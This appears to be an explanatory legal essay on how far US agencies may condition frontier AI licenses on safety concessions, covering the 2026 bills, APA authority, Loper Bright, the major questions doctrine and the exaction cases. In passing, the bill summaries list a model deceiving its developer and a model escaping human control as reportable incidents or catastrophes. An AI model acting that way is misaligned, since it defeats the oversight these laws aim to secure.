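# Legal limits on conditioning AI development licenses on safety concessions

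## What an AI license is and what governments want in return for it

A license is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. Airline pilots, pharmacists and nuclear power plants all need one. Under an AI development license, a company would need the government's consent before training or releasing a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. As of 4 December 2026, no US statute required that consent. One bill in Congress would require it before release, and two others would let officials block a dangerous model.

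Licenses usually come with license conditions, which are things the holder must do, allow or refrain from to get or keep the permission. The conditions at issue for AI are safety concessions: a commitment about conduct, an audit, access to the model or the company, or a payment. Under the US courts' unconstitutional conditions doctrine, government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit outright. The exact limits depend a good deal on which act the license covers and what the agency demands.

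### Permission first, or penalties afterwards

Most laws set general rules. A speed limit, for example, applies to every driver without anyone having to apply for permission, and the police act only against drivers they catch speeding. A driver's license requirement, by contrast, makes it unlawful to drive until an official grants permission.

Replacing a general rule with a license changes who has to act and who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under a general rule, a company proceeds on its own judgment, and the government has to find and prove any violation. Under a license, the company has to persuade the agency first, and an agency that does nothing has in effect refused. Officials also gain leverage because the applicant needs the license by a particular date, and they may use that leverage to obtain promises they could never have imposed on the whole industry by rule. The case for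 requiring permission first is clear for a danger like an engineered pandemic, because a fine afterwards can't undo the harm. The case against it is that officials who can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one will delay both.

Some powers fall in between. For example, a company may be free to release a model without asking, while an official may order it to stop. The company needs no license because release is allowed by default, and the government will normally have to justify the order.

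### Training, internal use and release

An agency that licenses training must decide before there is a model to test, so it has to rely on inputs such as computing power and security plans. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text) uses computing power, the usual proxy. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run. Any estimate of harm made before training is a forecast, which makes it harder to show that a license condition fits the harm.

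Internal use means running a model inside the company, for example to write the code for its successor. Drafters can leave it out of a license by accident. The July text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a license to deploy, on that definition, would leave a company free to run the model in-house indefinitely. The drafters addressed this gap elsewhere by requiring large developers' safety plans to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model".

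Release is the easiest of these acts to assess because the model exists, evaluators can test it, and outsiders are about to bear the risk. Refusal at this stage also hurts the company most, because it has already spent the money. (The top tier of developers in the July bill starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.) Licensing release may also raise free speech issues, since much of what these models produce is text. A rule that forbids speech unless an official approves it first is a prior restraint, which US courts view with deep suspicion.

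Release can also happen in stages. Under the July bill, opening a model to new kinds of fine-tuning, adding a feature, or publishing its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) can call for a new risk assessment. A licensing statute would have to specify which of these changes require a new license.

### Four kinds of demand

The July FRONTIER bill is a convenient source of clauses, even though the only licenses in it go to auditors and none to developers.

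**Commitments about conduct.** Section 4(a) would oblige a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, meaning its documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The company chooses its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements set by the regulator, but because it must "comply with" the framework, those choices become legal duties. The company may revise the framework but must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

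Commitments can require specific steps or outcomes. Testing whether a model can help with bioweapons before releasing it is a step. A duty to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level is an end-result condition, which makes the license holder responsible for the outcome and leaves it to work out the steps. The July bill contains an end-result standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could apply that standard to the same model and disagree completely.

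Under section 4(c) a large developer must each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with its framework, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. Developers in the top tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization, which is a government-approved private auditor. The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules, while the verification organization judges whether those rules and the company's practice are good enough. If models it verified turn out to fall short, the regulator must revoke the organization's license, unless the organization had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

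**Access to models or premises.** The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office says the verification organization, a private firm, would have a right of "access to unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time". A government could demand more than documents, such as the model weights or a place in the developer's building for its own staff. Constitutional limits on searches apply most directly when government officials have the access.

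**Payments.** The summary of the July bill lists no license fee. The closest clause allows a developer to "compensate a third party" for an audit that the same subsection requires, so the developer must spend the money, but it goes to a private firm rather than the Treasury. A future license could require a fee to cover the regulator's costs, a share of revenue, or a minimum budget for safety research. Civil penalties differ from these payment conditions because a company owes them only if it breaks a rule. In the July bill, they run up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order.

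### Earlier proposals

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached Congress in 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated it, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short bipartisan framework that proposed an independent oversight body. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have needed a license from this body, which would have required them to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review frontier models before deployment, but only for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have had the Energy Department run the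 testing and barred developers that did not take part from deploying their models, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

None of these became law, and for a time the debate shifted to disclosure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release, a much weaker requirement than a license. CSIS likewise saw a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, while the federal government was opposing any state regulation of frontier AI.

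Federal practice changed in 2026 before the statutes did. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. Four members of Congress responded with a letter, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In July, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly after the administration approved the launch, according to the Center for American Progress. By September, Senator Adam Schiff of California was calling for legislation. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) describes independent monitors inside the AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions.

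### The bills as they stood on 4 December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three serious proposals. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only full licensing regime of the three. Developers would need approval to release an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would test it. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

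The SAFE AI Act comes from Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on 2 December, so it was not yet a formal bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. In practice the act may differ little from MONITOR, since either way a company would have to wait for the government's answer before anyone could use its model.

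One clause of the SAFE draft has no counterpart in the earlier proposals. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. I expect any developer's lawyer would call it the demand most open to legal challenge, because it limits how fast a company may improve its product before there is any particular model to judge.

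The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also lists civil penalties and incident reporting in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Apart from an emergency power to halt a model, most of this would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

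The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the first, H.R. 9925. It is dated 23 July and had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In November, Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte's name on it. The largest change concerns the states. The July bill would have barred them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision sets a federal floor that states may build on.

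The revision also widens the definition of catastrophe. The July bill covered weapons assistance, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control, when any of these caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Trahan added recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. The revised bill is still the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

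| Bill | Who tests and who decides | What the developer must do | If the developer refuses or the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (introduced 3 December) | Verification organizations test; the government approves | Get approval before release | No lawful release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, 2 December) | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block | Meet federal standards, admit evaluators, report incidents, keep to any growth bounds that CAISI sets | Blocked release, civil penalties |
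| FRONTIER Act, revised (November) | Verification organizations test; the government can block dangerous models | Undergo independent verification, without binding federal safety standards | Possible block on the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | Private auditors and verification organizations assess; no advance approval | Publish and follow a framework, undergo audits, report incidents | Penalties up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching one |

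Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block certain releases. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Unlike the three bills above, the draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

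None of these bills was close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills cleared by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They would do so in a friendlier chamber, because Democrats won both houses in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

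### State laws that require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, but none of them issues a license. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws use a revenue test only to identify "large" developers. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

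A developer that has filed and published what these laws require can release its model immediately, even if officials disapprove of it. Because the states have no permit to withhold, most of the law on permits does not apply to them. Developers can still object that a disclosure law compels speech.

That contrast may not last. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, both of which go well beyond disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

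### The order of questions in court

If Congress passed a licensing act and a developer sued over a condition that an agency attached to its license, a US court would normally ask first whether Congress had authorized the agency to impose that condition. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and judges prefer not to decide a constitutional question if they can resolve the case on another ground. If the statute itself required an annual audit, as the July FRONTIER bill would, the agency's power to require it would hardly be in doubt. But if officials devised the condition themselves under a general mandate to keep models safe, the developer could argue that they had exceeded their authority.

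License demands can also raise constitutional questions. Requiring payments or the surrender of trade secrets may conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Inspections may conflict with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and requiring disclosure or approval before release may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Congress cannot cure a violation of any of these amendments by drafting the law more clearly.

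Courts usually consider procedure last, asking whether the agency consulted the public, gave reasons and heard the developer's side. A court may address an obvious procedural error earlier, since that too lets it avoid a constitutional ruling. The July bill would have required the regulator to make its rules under section 553 of title 5, the federal process of public notice and comment.

If a court strikes down a license condition, what the government can do next depends on why it lost. If the agency lacked statutory power, it has to go back to Congress for clearer authority. If it failed to follow the required procedure, it can often reimpose the same condition some months later by doing so. If the condition violated constitutional rights, the problem is much harder to fix, and the government may have to narrow the demand, pay compensation for what it takes, or drop the condition.

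## What conditions a licensing agency has the power to impose

An agency may attach a condition to a license only if a statute allows it to. The power to refuse a license does not include the power to impose any condition the agency chooses. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) includes the scope of agency authority among the legal constraints on any licensing scheme for AI models.

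The rule appears in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general federal statute on how agencies must behave. Its definition of a license, in 5 U.S.C. 551(8), takes in any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration" or "other form of permission". Licensing, under 551(9), covers granting and refusing a license and also limiting, amending or "conditioning" it. Section 558(b) then bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing a substantive rule or order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". A license condition falls under that bar because the APA treats the outcome of a licensing proceeding as an order. (Section 558(c) separately protects holders whose licenses an agency wants to withdraw.)

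Because the APA defines "license" so broadly, a bill's label does little to settle whether the bill creates one. Section 4(k) of the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives would forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The heading calls this registration, which the APA lists as a form of license. In practice, though, it would work as a filing duty, because the subsection gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete statement and no power to add terms to it.

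### Who decides what "necessary for safety" means

Suppose a licensing act allowed "conditions necessary for safety", and the agency and a developer disagreed about what the phrase covers. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), US courts would usually have accepted the agency's reading if the phrase was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

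The facts resemble a dispute that AI developers may soon have. A fisheries statute allowed the government to put observers on fishing boats to collect data, and the agency decided that the owners of herring boats should also pay the observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute permits, and it sent the case back without ruling on the payments. An agency can still win under this standard. In July 2025 a federal district judge in Rhode Island reconsidered the companion case without deferring to the agency and again upheld the payments.

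Congress can return some of this judgment to the agency. In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that some statutes expressly ask an agency to define a term, such as the law requiring nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. The Court also accepted that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" give an agency discretion. A court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. So "conditions that the Under Secretary considers necessary for safety" gives the agency more discretion than "conditions necessary for safety", although under either wording a court would decide whether "safety" includes, for example, a model's effect on jobs.

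An agency must make reasoned decisions even when its statute is worded flexibly. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the statute let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court held that EPA could not make that finding while treating a cost of $9.6 billion a year as irrelevant. An AI licensing agency whose statute had similar wording would have to consider what its conditions cost developers.

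### Powers too large for general words

Courts expect Congress to use plain terms when it grants an agency a power of great economic or political significance. This is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first adopted by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). One section of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA had generally used it to make individual plants run more cleanly. In 2015 EPA read the same words to let it shift electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. It projected that coal's share would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. The Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that EPA needed "clear congressional authorization" and didn't have it. The Court cited the size of the change, EPA's reliance on an old and little-used section, and Congress's repeated refusal to enact anything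 similar.

Justice Elena Kagan answered in dissent that Congress uses broad words on purpose, because legislators know they can't foresee every problem and leave new ones to an expert agency. This reasoning explains well why Congress might want an AI agency, but it did not persuade the majority.

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student loan case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained the major questions doctrine with an everyday example. A parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says "make sure the kids have fun" has not agreed to an overnight trip to an amusement park, even though the kids would have fun there. Barrett added that context can supply permission, as it might if the parent had left amusement park tickets on the counter. The justices still disagree about how large a role the doctrine should play. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), six of them agreed that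 a presidential power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include a power to impose tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the doctrine.

Unlike the neglected statutory section in *West Virginia*, an AI licensing act would be new, and licensing would be its main purpose. Ordinary safety conditions should therefore survive the major questions doctrine. The doctrine is a bigger threat to officials who rely on older laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticized the government for using powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" against one AI company and called for legislation.

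Congress could also err in the other direction by granting a power with no limits, because the nondelegation doctrine bars it from giving away its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court's main recent ruling on the doctrine is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies contribute to a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had in effect let the agency set its own tax, but the Court upheld the scheme 6 to 3. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and it must give more guidance when the power is more sweeping.

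A licensing act that defined catastrophic risk and directed an agency to reduce it would almost certainly be definite enough as a legal instruction to the agency. Even the July FRONTIER standard, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is probably definite enough for that purpose. But it gives developers much less guidance on what they must do, and a lack of such guidance was part of the reason two terms of San Francisco's sewage permit were struck down.

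### The San Francisco permit

San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and storm water that arrive through the same pipes, and in heavy rain the system can overflow into the Pacific. The Clean Water Act requires a permit for these discharges. The city's permit is 300 pages long and, by the city's account in The Washington Times (2025), strictly details the necessary pollution controls.

The city objected to two general terms near the end of these detailed provisions. One prohibited any discharge that would contribute to a violation of water quality standards in the receiving waters. The other prohibited any treatment or discharge that would create pollution, contamination or nuisance, as California law defines them. Neither specified what the city had to build, measure or stop doing. A divided appeals court panel upheld both terms, according to Dickinson Wright's *Supreme Court Limits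 EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits*.

On 4 March 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA*, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court by 5 votes to 4 and held that EPA has no authority to include permit terms that "make the permittee responsible for the quality of the water" into which it discharges (quoted in SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). The majority called these terms "end-result" requirements.

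Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion began with the text of the Clean Water Act, which requires "any more stringent limitation" that is necessary to meet water quality standards or to implement them. Alito reasoned that a limitation is a restriction imposed from outside. If a permit names only a result and the city must work out how to reach it, the real restriction is the plan the city writes for itself. He also reasoned that implementing a standard means taking concrete steps toward it, and that Congress gave EPA the job of choosing those steps.

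The Act's history supported this reading. Before 1972, officials had to start from dirty water and work backward to the polluters. Congress gave up on that method and limited each discharger directly. The present Act has no procedure for dividing responsibility among several dischargers that discharge into the same bay.

Alito also relied on the Act's permit shield, which treats a holder that complies with its permit as complying with the Act. The shield would offer little protection if a holder could follow every instruction and still be in breach because of the state of the ocean. Alito wrote that a city which "punctiliously follows every specific requirement in its permit" might face "crushing penalties", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules for San Francisco ocean discharges of polluted storm water* (2025).

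Barrett dissented on this point, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. Barrett argued that a limit on results is still a limitation in ordinary English, no matter who has to work out how to meet it. Congress had given EPA broad authority to protect water quality standards. Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA’s Ability to Protect Water* quotes Barrett asking why that authority would not let EPA forbid dischargers to violate those standards. Barrett also warned that the ruling could hurt permit holders, because an agency that can't yet specify the right steps, and may no longer fall back on a general prohibition, might delay or refuse the permit. About a third of renewals under the program were already backlogged, according to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025).

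Most readers will probably find the dissent's argument about plain English more convincing than the majority's, but the majority's points about the shield and the pre-1972 law are harder to answer.

The ruling is also narrower than it first looked. San Francisco's main argument would have removed every permit term written in words rather than numbers, but Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* points out that the Court did not go that far. Eight justices rejected the city's claim that EPA may only limit the discharge itself. Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority* (2025) slightly overstates the decision by reading it as requiring EPA to "instruct permittees on how to achieve" a standard, since EPA may still cap the amount of a pollutant leaving a pipe and let the permit holder choose how to meet the cap.

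### "Shall not cause catastrophic harm"

A condition that a licensed model "shall not cause catastrophic harm" is an end-result condition of the kind that the Court rejected. An AI agency might be tempted to write one because it is short, covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and doesn't require the agency to know how to make a model safe.

Whether a license condition that requires a result would fail depends first on the wording of the licensing act. In *San Francisco*, the Court interpreted the words "limitation" and "implement" in the Clean Water Act in light of that act's history. If Congress authorized "conditions" on AI licenses, the agency could argue that a condition can specify a result as well as a method. The developer's case would be stronger if the licensing act used the Clean Water Act's vocabulary or shielded developers that comply with their licenses from liability.

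Some of the majority's concerns would apply to a license condition however it was worded. Harm from a model often has several contributors, such as a user with bad intentions, a thief who stole the weights, or a second company's model working alongside the first. The July FRONTIER text partly addresses this with a test of whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, and it excludes harm done in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. A condition using that definition would be clearer than California's "nuisance" about which harms count, but the developer still wouldn't know which precautions were enough. Jones Day sees fair notice to regulated parties as a continuing interest of the Court, and a developer could raise a lack of notice under any licensing statute.

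The agency would be on firmer ground if it regulated the output of the developer's own models. It could set a maximum score on a named test of bioweapons assistance and let the developer choose how to get below it. It could also have the developer propose a safety plan, review it, and make the approved steps conditions of the license. Both approaches require the agency to know something about which tests and precautions work, and that knowledge is patchy for frontier models. Barrett warned that an agency that cannot write a specific condition may simply withhold the license, and her warning has some force here.

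Congress can avoid the problem by writing the result into the statute. The July FRONTIER text does this with its rule for revoking auditors' licenses when models they verified fall short. Because the rule is in the bill, nobody could claim the agency invented it.

### Nuclear plants, drugs and dams

Congress has written condition clauses for dangerous or disruptive technologies before, with very different amounts of detail.

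| License | Power to set conditions | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant (Atomic Energy Act) | Terms and conditions that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prescribes to carry out the Act | The Act's purposes, chiefly public health and safety and national security |
| New drug (Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | Studies after approval to investigate serious risks; risk programs that may include training for prescribers, certified pharmacies or patient monitoring | A study requires a finding that routine safety reporting and surveillance won't be enough; restrictions on use must match a specific serious risk and not unduly burden patients' access |
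| Hydropower dam (Federal Power Act) | Listed conditions, including protection of fish and wildlife, plus other conditions "not inconsistent with" the Act | Consistency with the Act; for some conditions, another department decides |

The nuclear clause is the broadest. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington called the statutory scheme "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency. The court was upholding a decision not to make a Florida plant protect itself against enemy attack, so the same breadth that lets the commission demand a precaution also lets it decline to. (Changes to an existing nuclear license face a further test, the commission's backfit rule.)

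The drug clauses are much more specific, partly because of a case that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost. In the early 1970s the FDA approved methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, but restricted which pharmacies could dispense it because it feared the drug would reach illegal users. In *American Pharmaceutical Association v. Weinberger* (1974), a federal district court held that the statute's requirement that drugs be "safe" referred to their safety when used as intended, and that diversion to illegal users was a matter for the Justice Department. The appeals court affirmed in 1976. In 2007 Congress added the present risk programs to the statute and expressly gave the FDA power to restrict how companies distribute certain drugs.

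A developer could make the same argument about an AI licensing act that only required models to be "safe". Much of legislators' concern is about misuse, such as a user asking for help with a weapon, and under the methadone court's reasoning the agency might lack the power to address it. Naming misuse in the statute would remove the doubt.

Congress can let one agency issue a license and another set some of its conditions, as it did in the Federal Power Act. When a dam project occupies an Indian reservation, the license must contain whatever conditions the responsible department, usually Interior, considers necessary to protect the reservation. The energy regulator tried to leave some of these conditions out of a license for a water project in southern California. In *Escondido Mutual Water Co. v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the regulator had to include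 them even if it disagreed. A court could then review whether they were reasonably related to protecting the reservation, consistent with the Act and supported by substantial evidence. Congress could similarly let the Energy Department, which has expertise in nuclear weapons, set the nuclear conditions in an AI license issued by the Commerce Department.

A license condition can be lawful even if it makes the licensed project uneconomic. The city of Tacoma argued that new water-flow requirements would do this to its Cushman dams and so amounted to closing them. In *City of Tacoma v. FERC* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a regulator with power to refuse a new license could also impose reasonable and necessary conditions, even if they led the owner to reject the license. The ruling would help an AI agency that required expensive safety tests, but only if the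 agency had statutory power to require them.

### Two clauses and three conditions

The conditions an agency can impose depend on how its statute is drafted. Under a hypothetical broad clause, the agency "may attach such conditions as it considers necessary for safety". Under a hypothetical list clause, it may require developers to report critical safety incidents, run specified tests before release, secure model weights, and take "other measures reasonably necessary to administer these requirements".

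**An incident-reporting duty** is lawful under both clauses. Regulators can't supervise a license without information, so a court would readily find reports necessary for safety. Under the list clause, the dispute would be over what counts as an incident. The July FRONTIER text would require a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. It defines incidents as theft of or tampering with model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and certain cases where a model deceives its own developer. Under that definition, an agency could not demand a report every time a user got past a model's safeguards. The text does allow the regulator to require extra information in each report, which is a smaller power than adding new kinds of incident.

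**A required safety test** also fits both clauses if it comes before release. Under the broad clause, the developer would mostly have to challenge the agency's reasoning, for example by showing that the test measured nothing dangerous or that the agency had ignored its cost. Under the list clause, which covers tests "before release", the agency could not order a test of a model that the company was using only in-house. The reporting rules in the July FRONTIER text avoid this problem by explicitly covering internal use and requiring a summary of its risks every three months.

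Lists can also go out of date. Under the July text, the regulator may raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but may not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law, and the regulator could not bring them under it without Congress.

**A bound on capability growth**, like the one in the SAFE draft, would probably fail under the broad clause. The agency would argue that if it may refuse a dangerous model, it may take the milder step of slowing progress toward one. But setting the pace of a whole industry is a much larger power than refusing one model, and a court applying *West Virginia* would look for clear authorization from Congress. If Congress passed the SAFE draft without the growth clause, the agency's position would be even weaker, because a court could infer that Congress had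 considered the power and withheld it.

The list clause gives the agency even less authority to limit growth. Such a limit is not reporting, testing or security, and courts usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the items before it. The catch-all in the July FRONTIER text is narrower still, since it covers only rules "reasonably necessary to the administration" of the system for licensing auditors. Emergency powers would not authorize a standing limit on growth either. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE bill's emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and a standing limit applies before any such danger exists.

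Congress can settle the matter by setting the pace of development itself. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. No court could say that the department had invented the pause, although its length would depend on how quickly the department wrote the rules.

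The SAFE draft, by contrast, expressly gives the power to an agency, which answers most of the objection from *West Virginia*. CAISI would still have to choose what to measure, and the choice matters because developers can't predict exactly how capable a training run will make a model. A limit on capabilities is therefore close to an end-result condition, and a company could violate it because a model turned out more capable than expected. A company can check whether it will comply with a limit on inputs, such as a cap on computing power, before it starts the run.

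## The exaction test and whether it reaches AI licenses

A condition that Congress has clearly authorized may still violate the Constitution. The government's oldest reply is that nobody has a right to a license, so officials who may refuse one outright may also grant it on any terms they like. An applicant who declines the terms is no worse off than one who was refused. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, used this reasoning against a policeman who had lost his job over political activity, writing that the man might have a right to talk politics but had no right to be a policeman.

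The argument is hard to dismiss, because a license with a harsh condition gives the applicant one more option than a refusal. But people need the government's permission for many things, and a government free to set any terms could get them to give up their rights, one at a time, in exchange for permission.

### Why officials may not demand everything they could refuse

US courts reject the argument for that reason, following the Supreme Court's *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926). The Frost company hauled citrus fruit over California's highways under a single private contract. State law required such haulers to get a certificate from the Railroad Commission. California's supreme court read the law to mean that a private hauler who took the certificate became a common carrier, with duties to the public and rates under the commission's control. Everyone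 accepted that the state could not order that change directly. But the state court reasoned that because California could keep private haulers off its highways altogether, it could admit them on this condition.

Justice George Sutherland's majority opinion reasoned that the state's power to close its highways in proper cases did not give it the power, which it otherwise lacked, to turn a private business into a public one. In reality, Sutherland wrote, the hauler had no choice "except a choice between the rock and the whirlpool". He argued that if a state could demand one constitutional right in exchange for a privilege, it could demand all of them. Under the opinion, a state may still usually attach conditions to a privilege that it could withhold, but it may not require the holder to give up a constitutional right.

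Sutherland also noticed that the condition did nothing to protect the roads. Its evident purpose was to shield existing common carriers from competition. The later property cases depend on the same kind of mismatch between a demand and its official reason.

A developer could not rely on the right protected in *Frost*, which came from a broad reading of the Due Process Clause that the Court gave up in the 1930s. But the reasoning in *Frost* survived and now protects other rights. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas junior college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticized its governing board. The teacher had no tenure, so on Holmes's view he had no claim. The Supreme Court held that the college could let the contract lapse for almost any reason, but not to punish speech.

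In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what a group professes outside the program. By the same logic, an agency that licenses AI could more easily defend a condition about the licensed model than one about the developer's public opinions.

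The rule needs a separate version for property because the Constitution lets the government take property as long as it pays. Towns routinely ask builders for land without paying, such as a strip beside the road outside a new shopping center. If they could never do this, they would have to refuse many projects that they could otherwise approve. But without any limit, a town could stop buying land and wait to demand it until each owner needed a permit. A demand for property or money in exchange for a permit is called an exaction, and the Supreme Court has explained in four main cases which exactions are unconstitutional.

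### From a beach path to a fee schedule

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beachfront house with a larger one. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their land along the beach. It argued that the larger house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court assumed that protecting the view could justify refusing the permit, and it would have accepted a demand for a public viewing spot on the property. But a path for people already on the beach did not help people on the road see the ocean. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the demand was "an out-and-out plan of extortion" because it lacked an essential nexus, meaning a link between what a permit condition demands and the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

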